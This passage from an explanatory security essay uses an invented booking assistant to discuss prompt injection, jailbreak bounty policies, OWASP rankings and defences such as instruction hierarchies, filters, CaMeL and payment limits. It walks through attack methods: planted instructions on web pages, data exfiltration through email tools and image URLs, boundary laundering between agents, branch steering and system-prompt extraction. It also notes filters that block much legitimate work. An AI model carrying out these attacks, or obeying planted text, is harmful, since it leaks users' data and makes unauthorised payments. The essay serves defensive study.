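It was unclear whether Google's older rules covered false praise. They applied to injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that affect victims. A customer does choose a hotel based on the answer, but Google may have meant automated decisions. The rule against misleading content did not settle the question because it applied to content that people generated in their own sessions.

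The refund gets Microsoft's highest rating and Google's highest possible payment, but it may be the least harmful of the four outcomes for the customer, who gains $150 at the travel company's expense. The stolen bookings could matter much more to her, since a scammer could use them to deceive her. Microsoft rates the theft lower because she has to click.

This ranking makes more sense if the refund is evidence of what else the attacker could do. A sentence that triggers a $150 refund without a click might also trigger a cancellation or a thousand refunds. But then severity depends on the limits that the payment software enforces. Google's older rules, which treated impact and probability separately, were better suited to this than Microsoft's table is.

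In the CVSS column, three very different outcomes score 5.3 because the formula gives small losses of integrity and confidentiality the same weight. The theft scores 4.3 if the assessor considers one customer's bookings a low loss of confidentiality and 6.5 if they count as a high one. That judgement affects the score more than the click, which lowers it by about one point. All of these scores assume that asking about parking does not count as user interaction. If an assessor decided that it did, the three scores of 5.3 would fall to 4.3.

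Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a successful demonstration of a similar attack. Its researchers used a simple prompt injection to make a travel agent built with Copilot Studio leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Tenable addressed its advice to the companies that build such agents. This points to a gap in the example's ratings, because a bounty covers only the products of the company that runs it. If a travel company gives a rented model an unlimited refund tool, the provider can reasonably call the result the travel company's mistake, and the person who found it may have nowhere to report it.

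### The dispute over jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. Staff would struggle to identify duplicate reports, which matters because the bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw. Any model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so eliminating them could be impossible.

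The second and third reasons apply almost as well to indirect prompt injection, which Google does reward. An attacker can reword a planted instruction as easily as a jailbreak, and nobody knows how to make a model ignore every version. But a report of stolen data often reveals something specific to fix. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could fix the way Copilot loaded images without making the model immune to instructions in emails. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text seldom reveals such a specific fix, although Anthropic did train a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5.

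Google's most important reason is therefore that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is convincing for a rude poem but not for instructions on making a weapon, because a rule that counts only harm to other users of the product would exclude the weapon's victims. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", and report that researchers consistently asked Google to do more to include them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

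OpenAI's private bounties show that a company can overcome all three objections by narrowing the question. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The five questions define the harm in advance, so staff do not have to argue about the impact of each report. Only the first complete success earns the full reward, which limits the problem of duplicates. The endless supply of jailbreaks also matters less, because OpenAI is paying to learn whether anyone can find such a jailbreak at all.

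The drawback of this design is secrecy. OpenAI accepted only vetted applicants, limited the test to one product, Codex Desktop, and required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. Some secrecy is sensible when a successful prompt could help someone make a biological weapon. But outsiders can't tell how many people tried or how close they came to succeeding, and a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak outside the programme can't simply claim the reward.

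Critics also object to how companies handle less extreme cases. According to TecnetOne, a security company, the engineer John Russell said he had found four vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed its system prompt. Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria. Microsoft was following its published rule, at least on the system prompt, and the advice not to keep secrets in system prompts supports that rule. Russell would have had a stronger case if the prompt had contained a password or if exposing it had helped him reach another user's data.

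The critics have a stronger argument about the attack reported in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, which targets a coding assistant through the name of a file. The vendor said this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should prevent it. A programmer who agrees to trust a project has probably thought about whether its code is safe to run, but she may not realise that a filename can contain instructions her assistant will follow. A company that relies on users' consent should at least make sure they know what they are consenting to.

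Companies have good reasons to keep their bounties narrow. In October 2026, Google suspended a separate bounty for open-source software because of a flood of AI-generated reports (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Jailbreaks are easy to produce in bulk, so a public reward for every one could bury the few reports that matter. A bounty that accepted only universal jailbreaks, or only those that give substantial help towards serious harm, would be much easier to manage.

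A failure that a bounty excludes can still be common or harmful. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with records from the AI Incident Database and found that most real incidents involved content safety, while companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The database may exaggerate the difference, since journalists and users are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a quiet theft. Even so, a company that counts only security vulnerabilities will overlook many of the failures its users encounter.

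### OWASP's votes and incident counts

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list, but it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had relied on incident counts alone. This was the first edition to test practitioners' votes against such counts. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

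Invicti reports that the votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. To see what this means, suppose that each risk received a vote score $v$ and an incident score $d$, both between 0 and 1, and that OWASP combined them as

$$0.75\,v + 0.25\,d$$

A risk with every vote and no incidents would score 0.75. Even the risk with the most incidents would need a vote score above two-thirds to overtake it. OWASP's actual calculation may differ, but with weights like these, incidents can move a risk a few places and rarely overturn a strong consensus among voters.

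OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Its report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count does not show that injection is harmless.

The explanation is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The number of recorded incidents, $R$, is roughly

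$$R = A \times s \times r$$

where $A$ is the number of attempted attacks, $s$ the share that succeed and $r$ the share of successes that end up in a database under the right heading. OWASP's explanation is that defences keep $s$ low. The same count could result if criminals rarely attempted injections, or if databases missed most of the successful ones.

There are good reasons to suspect that $r$ is low. More than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no public channel for reports, and a failure that a company classes as a content issue is unlikely to receive a CVE number. Some injections may also be missing from the count because a public account that mentions only the resulting leak would be classified as sensitive information disclosure. The count could therefore understate the risk, as OWASP says, but OWASP's explanation could be wrong.

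The defence effect is also too convenient an explanation if OWASP applies it only to prompt injection. Companies have spent decades and a great deal of money on preventing data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks second, with votes and incidents in close agreement, so strong defences evidently don't always produce a low incident count. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing similar applications with and without defences, using logs of attempted and successful injections. If the explanation is right, the undefended applications should have many more successful attacks from a similar number of attempts.

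Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. Invicti suggests that voters are still thinking of chatbots whose mistakes a person can catch, whereas an agent may act on a wrong answer. The choice of sources could also explain the gap, since a database of AI harms is likely to contain many false answers that no vulnerability database would accept. Most of those answers probably involved no attacker, so the count is a poor measure of how often someone plants a falsehood on a hotel's page.

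## Choosing defences by the failure they must contain

Companies disagree about which failures count as vulnerabilities, but the travel company has to deal with all of them. Its booking assistant can reveal its instructions, recommend the wrong hotel, pay out money and explain how to break into a guest's room.

NIST and OWASP both advise designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. Vassilev and colleagues describe building a system on the assumption that its model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can reach it. The designer should expect a model with access to sensitive data to leak it, and a model that can trigger a harmful action to do so. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list describes the most effective approach to prompt injection as assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model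 may do and where its output may go.

A downstream control works only if there is a step between the model's output and the harm. Payment software can refuse a payment that the assistant requests. When the assistant makes a false recommendation, only the customer's own judgement can prevent a bad booking. An explanation of how to defeat a lock reaches the attacker as soon as it appears on his screen. The category of a failure therefore shows a designer where a control can go, if there is room for one at all.

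### A control for each kind of failure

Disclosure does little damage if the hidden context contains nothing that gives an attacker access. OWASP says permission checks must be deterministic and auditable, which language models currently are not. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access it needs. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP now also advises against relying on hidden context alone to enforce a permission. Leak detection is then a second line of defence, mainly for wording the company wants to keep from rivals.

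Preventing false answers requires control over sources. Natanzi and Tang list controls such as approved sources, labels that record where each passage came from, and checks that the material is still current. The travel company could take a hotel's location and prices from databases that hotels can't edit, and use the hotel's own page only for descriptions. Factual claims in an answer should also link to the passages behind them. A customer who sees that "quietest near the airport" comes from the hotel's page can then give the claim less weight. Ordinary software should check that the cited passage exists and comes from the named source, because a manipulated model can invent a citation.

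Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP also recommends having the model verify claims before acting on them. This is weaker protection against an attack, because the planted text can also mislead the model during the check. Korn's most successful planted documents did this by claiming that other sources were out of date.

To limit unauthorised actions, OWASP advises developers to give an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. An assistant that only needs to email the customer should not have a tool that accepts any address. A person can also confirm irreversible actions before the agent takes them. The confirmation screen should come from ordinary software and show the real amount and recipient, since a manipulated model could describe a $900 payment as $90. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) warns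 that users who must constantly approve actions may start approving everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

Asking the user for confirmation does not prevent policy circumvention, because the user is the attacker and will confirm. The main controls are refusal training, misuse classifiers and account-level measures. Vassilev and colleagues suggest monitoring, identity checks, bans and query limits. They also suggest reducing what a successful jailbreak can yield, by removing dangerous material from the training data or making a trained model "unlearn" it. However, researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned data.

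Banning an account makes sense only if the attacker owns it. When instructions on a hotel's web page hijack the assistant, the account belongs to the user who asked about the hotel, so a ban would punish the victim.

### Why one filter cannot do all four jobs

A filter checks only text, which often doesn't contain the fact needed to detect the harm. A request to refund $140 looks the same whether the correct amount is $140 or $60. A customer's message doesn't show whether the duty manager approved an exception, and a hotel's description doesn't show whether planes fly over the building. Recognising a leaked system prompt requires comparing the text with the hidden prompt, and recognising lock-breaking instructions requires judging what a reader could do with them. A filter trained to find instructions aimed at AI assistants does none of these checks.

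A defence against one failure may not prevent another, even when both failures belong to the same category. Natanzi and Tang point out that preventing a model from repeating its training data does not stop a search tool from returning documents the user should not see. Access rules for those documents do not protect a password in the system prompt.

Filters can also block a lot of legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent that used DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from less than 10% to zero. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and AutoDojo's own attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. This is a poor tradeoff, since the agent completed over a third fewer tasks to stop attacks that mostly failed anyway.

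Other filters interfere much less with the agent's tasks. In a test reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with either DeBERTa or PromptArmor as the filter, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. A filter like PromptArmor is worth having as an extra layer.

Willison objects that a filter that stops 99% of attacks still fails as security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is right for a mailbox full of private data, where one successful attack may be a disaster, but too strict for false praise for a hotel, where a 99% reduction would be a great success.

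### Training a model to rank instructions

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why providers train models to rank instructions by source. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction conflicts with the system's safety rules, and in an indirect injection, text from a tool conflicts with the user's request. A model that resolved these conflicts correctly would resist both attacks.

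OpenAI ranks system messages, which come from the model's provider, above messages from the application's developer. Users come next, and tool output comes last. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), its researchers define the ranking as a procedure. Call the full range of responses the model could give $R_0$, and call the responses that source $i$ permits $A_i$. Starting with the highest-ranked source, the model should update the set as follows:

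$$R_i = \begin{cases} R_{i-1} \cap A_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response} \\ R_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The travel company's refund limit, for example, rules out every response that grants a refund of more than $150. The model should still reply in Portuguese if a customer asks, because many responses satisfy both instructions, but it should ignore a demand for a $900 refund because no response satisfies both.

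To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues created tasks with a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether a response followed it. A second model, without safety restrictions, wrote a lower-priority message to make the model in training break the rule, tested it on that model and revised it based on the result. The model in training earned a reward only when its response passed the check. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

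After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority rule 94.1% of the time, up from 84.1%, averaged across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversations but no worse on science and mathematics tests. The gains are large compared with this loss, but human attackers still got the model to break the rule about one time in eight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise describes the ranking of instructions as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models.

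Some attacks would get past even a perfect ranking of instructions because they rely on false information. In the invented $900 refund example, the customer falsely claimed to have the duty manager's approval, but no instructions conflicted. A lie about aircraft noise also contains no instruction to rank.

A hotel's page might also ask the assistant to mention that hotel first. A model that follows the procedure literally should obey, because naming one suitable hotel first conflicts with nothing the customer asked for. Guo and colleagues regard tool output as untrusted, and a well-trained model should ignore the request, but the procedure itself gives the model no reason to ignore it.

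The number of ranks is another limitation. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* notes that training fixes the role labels. The travel company wants its own booking records to outrank hotels' web pages, but the model receives both as tool output, so both have the same rank.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A developer can instead keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposes a design in which a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under placeholder names, such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can tell the software to display that summary without receiving its contents.

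Willison describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design, using their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

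DeepMind's design, CaMeL (2025), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. For example, a customer might ask the booking assistant to email her arrival time to her hotel, using the address on the hotel's website.

1. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but not the hotel's page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that will open the page, extract the address and send the email.
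2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the page and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. It must return its answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these tags.
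5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy might allow the email only if the address is on the company's list of hotel contacts. Otherwise, the software refuses or asks the customer.

Hidden text on the page can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the page. The text can change the address, but the policy should catch that.

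*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a 2026 paper that formally compares such designs, shows why the tags are needed. In one attack on the plain two-model design, the quarantined model is made to copy private notes into a reply that the plan was always going to send, so the notes leak without any change to the plan. Tags let the software block such a reply. They can still miss information that leaks through the choice between two branches of a plan, which CaMeL has a strict mode to address.

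Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every state the program could reach, then checks the map against rules such as this one:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

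$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every possible path", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted text. Under the rule, a program may never send money if untrusted text determined the recipient or the amount. The rule would block the invented $140 refund based on a planted review, whereas a $150 ceiling would allow that refund.

If a plan breaks a rule, the checker rejects it before anything is sent or paid and returns the path on which the rule is broken. The planning model then tries to repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker can also reject some safe plans.

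#### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent delegates work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

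The database search agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included its summary in a request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model received the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, some request will let untrusted text influence another agent's plan.

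Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material derived from a tool. This is close to the separate slots Willison hoped for in 2022, except that software outside the model enforces the separation.

#### Protection and lost usefulness

The table compares several of these defences. Each study used its own attacks and tasks, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

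| Defence | Study | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Guo and colleagues | 36.2% | 11.8% | Win rate against an older model in chats fell from 71% to 66% |
| PromptArmor filter | *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 7.5% | 90% completed |
| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed |
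| CaMeL on each of several agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% | 0.2% | Success fell by 21.6 percentage points |
| Multi-CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% | 0.0% | Success fell by 24.8 percentage points |

CaMeL gave the best protection in both studies that tested it, but it made the system much less useful. Its lead over PromptArmor in protection is less certain than it looks, because the percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 40, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only two attacks. CaMeL's shortfall in completed tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

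Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before any data arrived. Sometimes the need for an extra step becomes clear only after a search returns results, and an ordinary agent can add that step while CaMeL can't. Stronger models plan better, and for the two strongest tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by about 14 points.

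But the strongest models also needed the protection least. None of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so on this benchmark adding CaMeL made the model less useful with no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed. CaMeL therefore gives a company a guarantee against some attacks that nobody has tried yet. That guarantee matters a lot for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably very little for one that recommends restaurants.

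CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because its planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the agent is allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks in the comparison, the protected agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. It also used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

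Attackers could still influence which branch the program took. The researchers put fake cookie notices inside advertisements, and the agent clicked on them because its plan already included dealing with such notices. They call this branch steering. The same thing could happen to a customer who asks the booking assistant to book whichever of two hotels is quieter. The plan includes both possible bookings, so a false claim on one hotel's page could change which one the assistant makes.

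*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither a CaMeL-style defence nor Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, clearly reduced successful attacks across five models. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which it was measured. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations of both defences and does not generalise the result to every version of either. A plausible explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so controlling which tools an agent may use achieves little. A developer who wants CaMeL's guarantee has to give the agent narrow tools with clear meanings.

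### Forbidding a dangerous combination

A simpler approach is to forbid certain combinations of abilities. In June 2025, Willison called access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta" for agents. An outsider needs all three to steal data through an agent. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the agent, and without external communication the data can't get out. A designer can therefore prevent this theft by allowing an agent only two of the three, without predicting how an attack will be worded. Willison later wrote about a related proposal called the "Agents Rule of Two".

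The booking assistant has all three abilities, because it can look up bookings, read hotels' pages and send email. The company could split it into two agents, one that reads hotels' pages but can't access bookings, and one that handles bookings but never receives text from hotels. But if the first agent can write instructions for the second, the forbidden combination returns through boundary laundering.

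The designer also has to find every route by which data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, data could leave through the address of an image that the chat window loaded automatically. Sandboxes restrict what a program can reach on a computer or network, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

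This rule addresses only data theft. An unauthorised refund requires no private data, and false praise requires only untrusted content. The rule also rules out useful features, such as checking a hotel's page against a customer's booking and emailing the hotel about a discrepancy.

The designs Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) openly make this trade by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Results from *AutoDojo* suggest that narrow tasks are safer even without other defences. On its banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. For the travel company, a button labelled "request a refund for this booking" is safer than an invitation to let the assistant sort out the whole trip.

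### The booking assistant redesigned

The travel company doesn't need every one of these architectures. The table shows a modest redesign, with most of the controls in ordinary software.

| Failure | Control | What the control stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked instructions | No keys in the hidden context, and no permissions enforced there | Theft of keys, and access gained by knowing the rules | Rivals can copy the wording |
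| False praise of a hotel | Location and prices from sources hotels can't edit; hotels' claims labelled and linked | A hotel's claim that looks like the assistant's own finding | Lies that customers believe anyway, fake reviews and errors in approved sources |
| Bookings sent to a stranger | Email only to the customer and the booked hotel; no outside links or images; no bookings for the component that reads hotels' pages | Data sent to an address the attacker chooses | A booked hotel that misuses the data it needs |
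| Unauthorised refund | A ceiling, one refund per booking, a daily total and an approval record, all in the payment software | $900 refunds and mass refunds | Small refunds for invented complaints |
| Instructions for breaking locks | The provider's training and misuse classifiers; customer logins, query limits and suspensions | Many casual attempts, and repeated attempts from one account | New jailbreaks and new accounts |
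| Fake request for card details | Links and phone numbers only from the company's records | A fake payment page or phone number in the answer | A false story that leads the customer to act elsewhere |
| An assistant kept busy by pointless tasks | Limits on requests and running time | Runaway costs | Slower service within the limits |

Consider the refund first. Let $a$ be the amount the model requests and $m$ the amount, if any, that a duty manager has approved in the company's records. The payment software pays only if

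$$a \leq \max(150,\, m)$$

The customer can influence $a$ by manipulating the model, but he can't change anything else in this rule. If he has extracted the system prompt, he knows the limit is $150. If he has also jailbroken the model so thoroughly that it writes whatever he wants, he can make it request $900, but the software will find no approval and reject the request.

The rule works only if the assistant can't write to the approval record. If the assistant had a tool for recording approvals, the customer could manipulate the assistant into creating one. A ceiling per refund doesn't limit the total, since a thousand refunds of $150 would cost $150,000, so the payment software also needs to enforce the limit of one refund per booking and the cap on the daily total.

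False praise gets past almost all of these controls. Suppose the hotel under the flight path says on its page that it is the quietest near the airport. Instruction ranking doesn't help because the claim contains no instruction to demote. CaMeL keeps the plan intact, but the false claim still passes through it as data. No private information leaves the system, so the rule against combining abilities doesn't apply. A sentence about a quiet hotel contains nothing for a misuse classifier to block. Asking the customer to confirm the booking doesn't help, because she believes the claim and wants the room.

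Source control is the only real remedy, but it is incomplete. The company could use official noise maps to assess how quiet each hotel is. It has no such source for judging whether the staff are friendly or the breakfast is good, so the assistant can only say who made the claim. The company might also offer free cancellation on rooms it recommends, so that customers lose less if they believe a false answer.

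### How a category can mislead a designer

The advice that a leaked system prompt is not the real risk is correct for a well-designed system, but following it is dangerous when nobody has checked the design. Suppose a hotel owner poses as a customer and gets a company's booking assistant to print its tool descriptions. He learns the email tool's field names and that it accepts any address. He then hides an instruction on his hotel's page using those exact names, and the assistant emails him other customers' bookings. If the company's engineers had classified the leak as harmless, they might never have checked the email tool.

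A better way to judge a leak is to assume that the attacker has the entire hidden context and ask what they could do next. If the other controls still hold, the leak exposes only the wording of that context. Otherwise, the company should repair the weak control, which is usually easier than preventing the model from revealing the context.

The choice of label can also lead to the wrong repair. An engineer who classifies the $900 refund as a guardrail bypass may add a sterner warning to the system prompt or ask for better refusal training, either of which might make the attack less likely to work. If the engineer classifies it as an unauthorised payment instead, they will look at the payment software, where a few lines of code would prevent it.

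The way a company classifies a failure can leave no team responsible for fixing it. Microsoft assesses manipulated output as a content issue, separately from security vulnerabilities. If the travel company copied this division, its security team would handle stolen bookings but might never hear about false recommendations. The people who read customer complaints would, but they probably couldn't change which sources the assistant uses. Yet a customer misled into booking a non-refundable room under a flight path may lose more money than one whose booking details leak.

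Real attacks also combine categories. Natanzi and Tang describe an injection that arrives in a poisoned document, uses disguised characters to avoid detection, makes the model leak its prompt and then calls a tool that has too many privileges. The company doesn't have to block every step, however it classifies the attack. It should start with a step where ordinary software can check something definite, such as whether an email address is on file.

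## Testing whether the defences hold

Suppose the travel company pays testers to attack its redesigned booking assistant, and 20 of their 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 2% whether those attempts produced 20 rude sentences or, for an assistant with access to email, stole the email from 20 mailboxes.

A single success rate can hide large differences in harm, as these invented figures show. Attempts to get a rude sentence succeed 10% of the time, and each success costs the company $5 in goodwill. Attempts to steal a mailbox succeed 0.1% of the time, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is therefore 50 cents per attempt for rude sentences and $50 per attempt for mailboxes. If testers try both equally often, the overall success rate is about 5%. A filter that stopped every rude sentence would cut that rate to 0.05% but leave 99% of the expected loss.

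In real tests, too, an average can hide large differences between tasks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that used planted text to try to make an agent perform five malicious tasks. These ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. The tests often succeeded in getting the agent to run a malicious program, which could open the way to many other attacks.

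*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections against models that draft compliance documents, reports an average attack success rate of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of attack, including attempts to steal data, succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded far more often.

One remedy is to weight each success by its severity. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an agent whose model obeyed the attacker completely. When outside software restricted only which tools the agent could use, 92% of attacks succeeded, and 62% led to an action the researchers rated as severe. Careful checks on the details of each request reduced the success rate by only a third, to 62%, but just 8% led to a severe action. However, the researchers rated severity by tool, so writing a false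 report scored 3 out of 10 regardless of the damage it might do. The travel company would do better to estimate losses in money.

### A measure for each kind of failure

| Failure | What counts as a success | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked hidden context | The attacker recovers a key, or a rule that gives access | Secrets attacked, with a fixed number of attempts at each |
| False answer | The answer endorses the attacker's claim with the planted text and not without it | Questions the attacker targeted |
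| Unauthorised action | The payment or email goes through | Attempts, and separately the scenarios tested |
| Policy circumvention | A complete forbidden answer that adds to what the attacker could find elsewhere | Forbidden questions tried |
| Social engineering | A person hands over information or money | People who received the false message |
| Service disruption | Cost or delay exceeds a set limit | Hostile requests sent |

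Tests that count false answers need a baseline, because a model may give the attacker's preferred answer without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, reports baselines of 3% for reviewing papers and 10% for reviewing code. An attack that appears to succeed 12% of the time in code review may therefore have had almost no effect.

When an attack tries to trigger an action, the tester should check what the whole system did, not just what the model requested. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran real tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which requested the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attack episodes. Software that tied permissions to the user's task let the action through in only 7.7% of episodes.

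Errors in judging matter most when real successes are rare. If a judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured rate is on average

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each. At a true rate of 0.5%, a judge that catches 95% of successes and miscounts just 1% of failures would report about 1.5%, and two-thirds of its reported successes would be false. Where possible, a program should check whether an email left the system, instead of a model judging whether the reply looks suspicious.

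### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so even a very low success rate $p$ per attempt can be dangerous. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$, so an attack with $p = 0.5\%$ has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. When a hotel owner plants text on his page, an attempt occurs each time a customer's assistant opens it, without any further action by the owner.

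The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. If none of 300 trials succeeded, the upper 95% bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

When none of $n$ attacks succeeds, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is approximately $3/n$. For the 720 failed attempts on Anthropic's coding tool, the bound is about 0.4% for the three models combined. At that rate, 500 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Small tests establish very little. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku resisted all 20 attacks in each condition, but the 95% interval for each, calculated by a slightly different method, reached 16.1%. To show a rate below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

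These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. Suppose half of all planted texts work 1% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who picks one text at random and uses it 500 times has about a 50% chance of success, not the 92% calculated from the average rate of 0.5%. NIST's five tasks show a similar effect. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, when the formula would also predict near certainty.

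Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failures and reuse whatever works. Defenders can interrupt them by closing accounts or fixing the flaw. A tester should therefore report the measured success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts rather than calculate the later figures from the first.

Leaving out the number of attempts can make a comparison meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that gave one jailbreak method 392 tries per question and a rival method a single scored answer. With 392 independent tries, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of questions. In their own experiment, they sent unaltered forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly variable. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods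 in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A test can measure a defence only against the attacks it contains. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) audited how well public benchmarks covered the attacks known as of May 2026. They took 932 papers from a database of research on language-model security and had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every mention of an attack on a model in use, excluding attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions, many of which referred to the same attack. One attack, GCG, had 29 names. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct groups.

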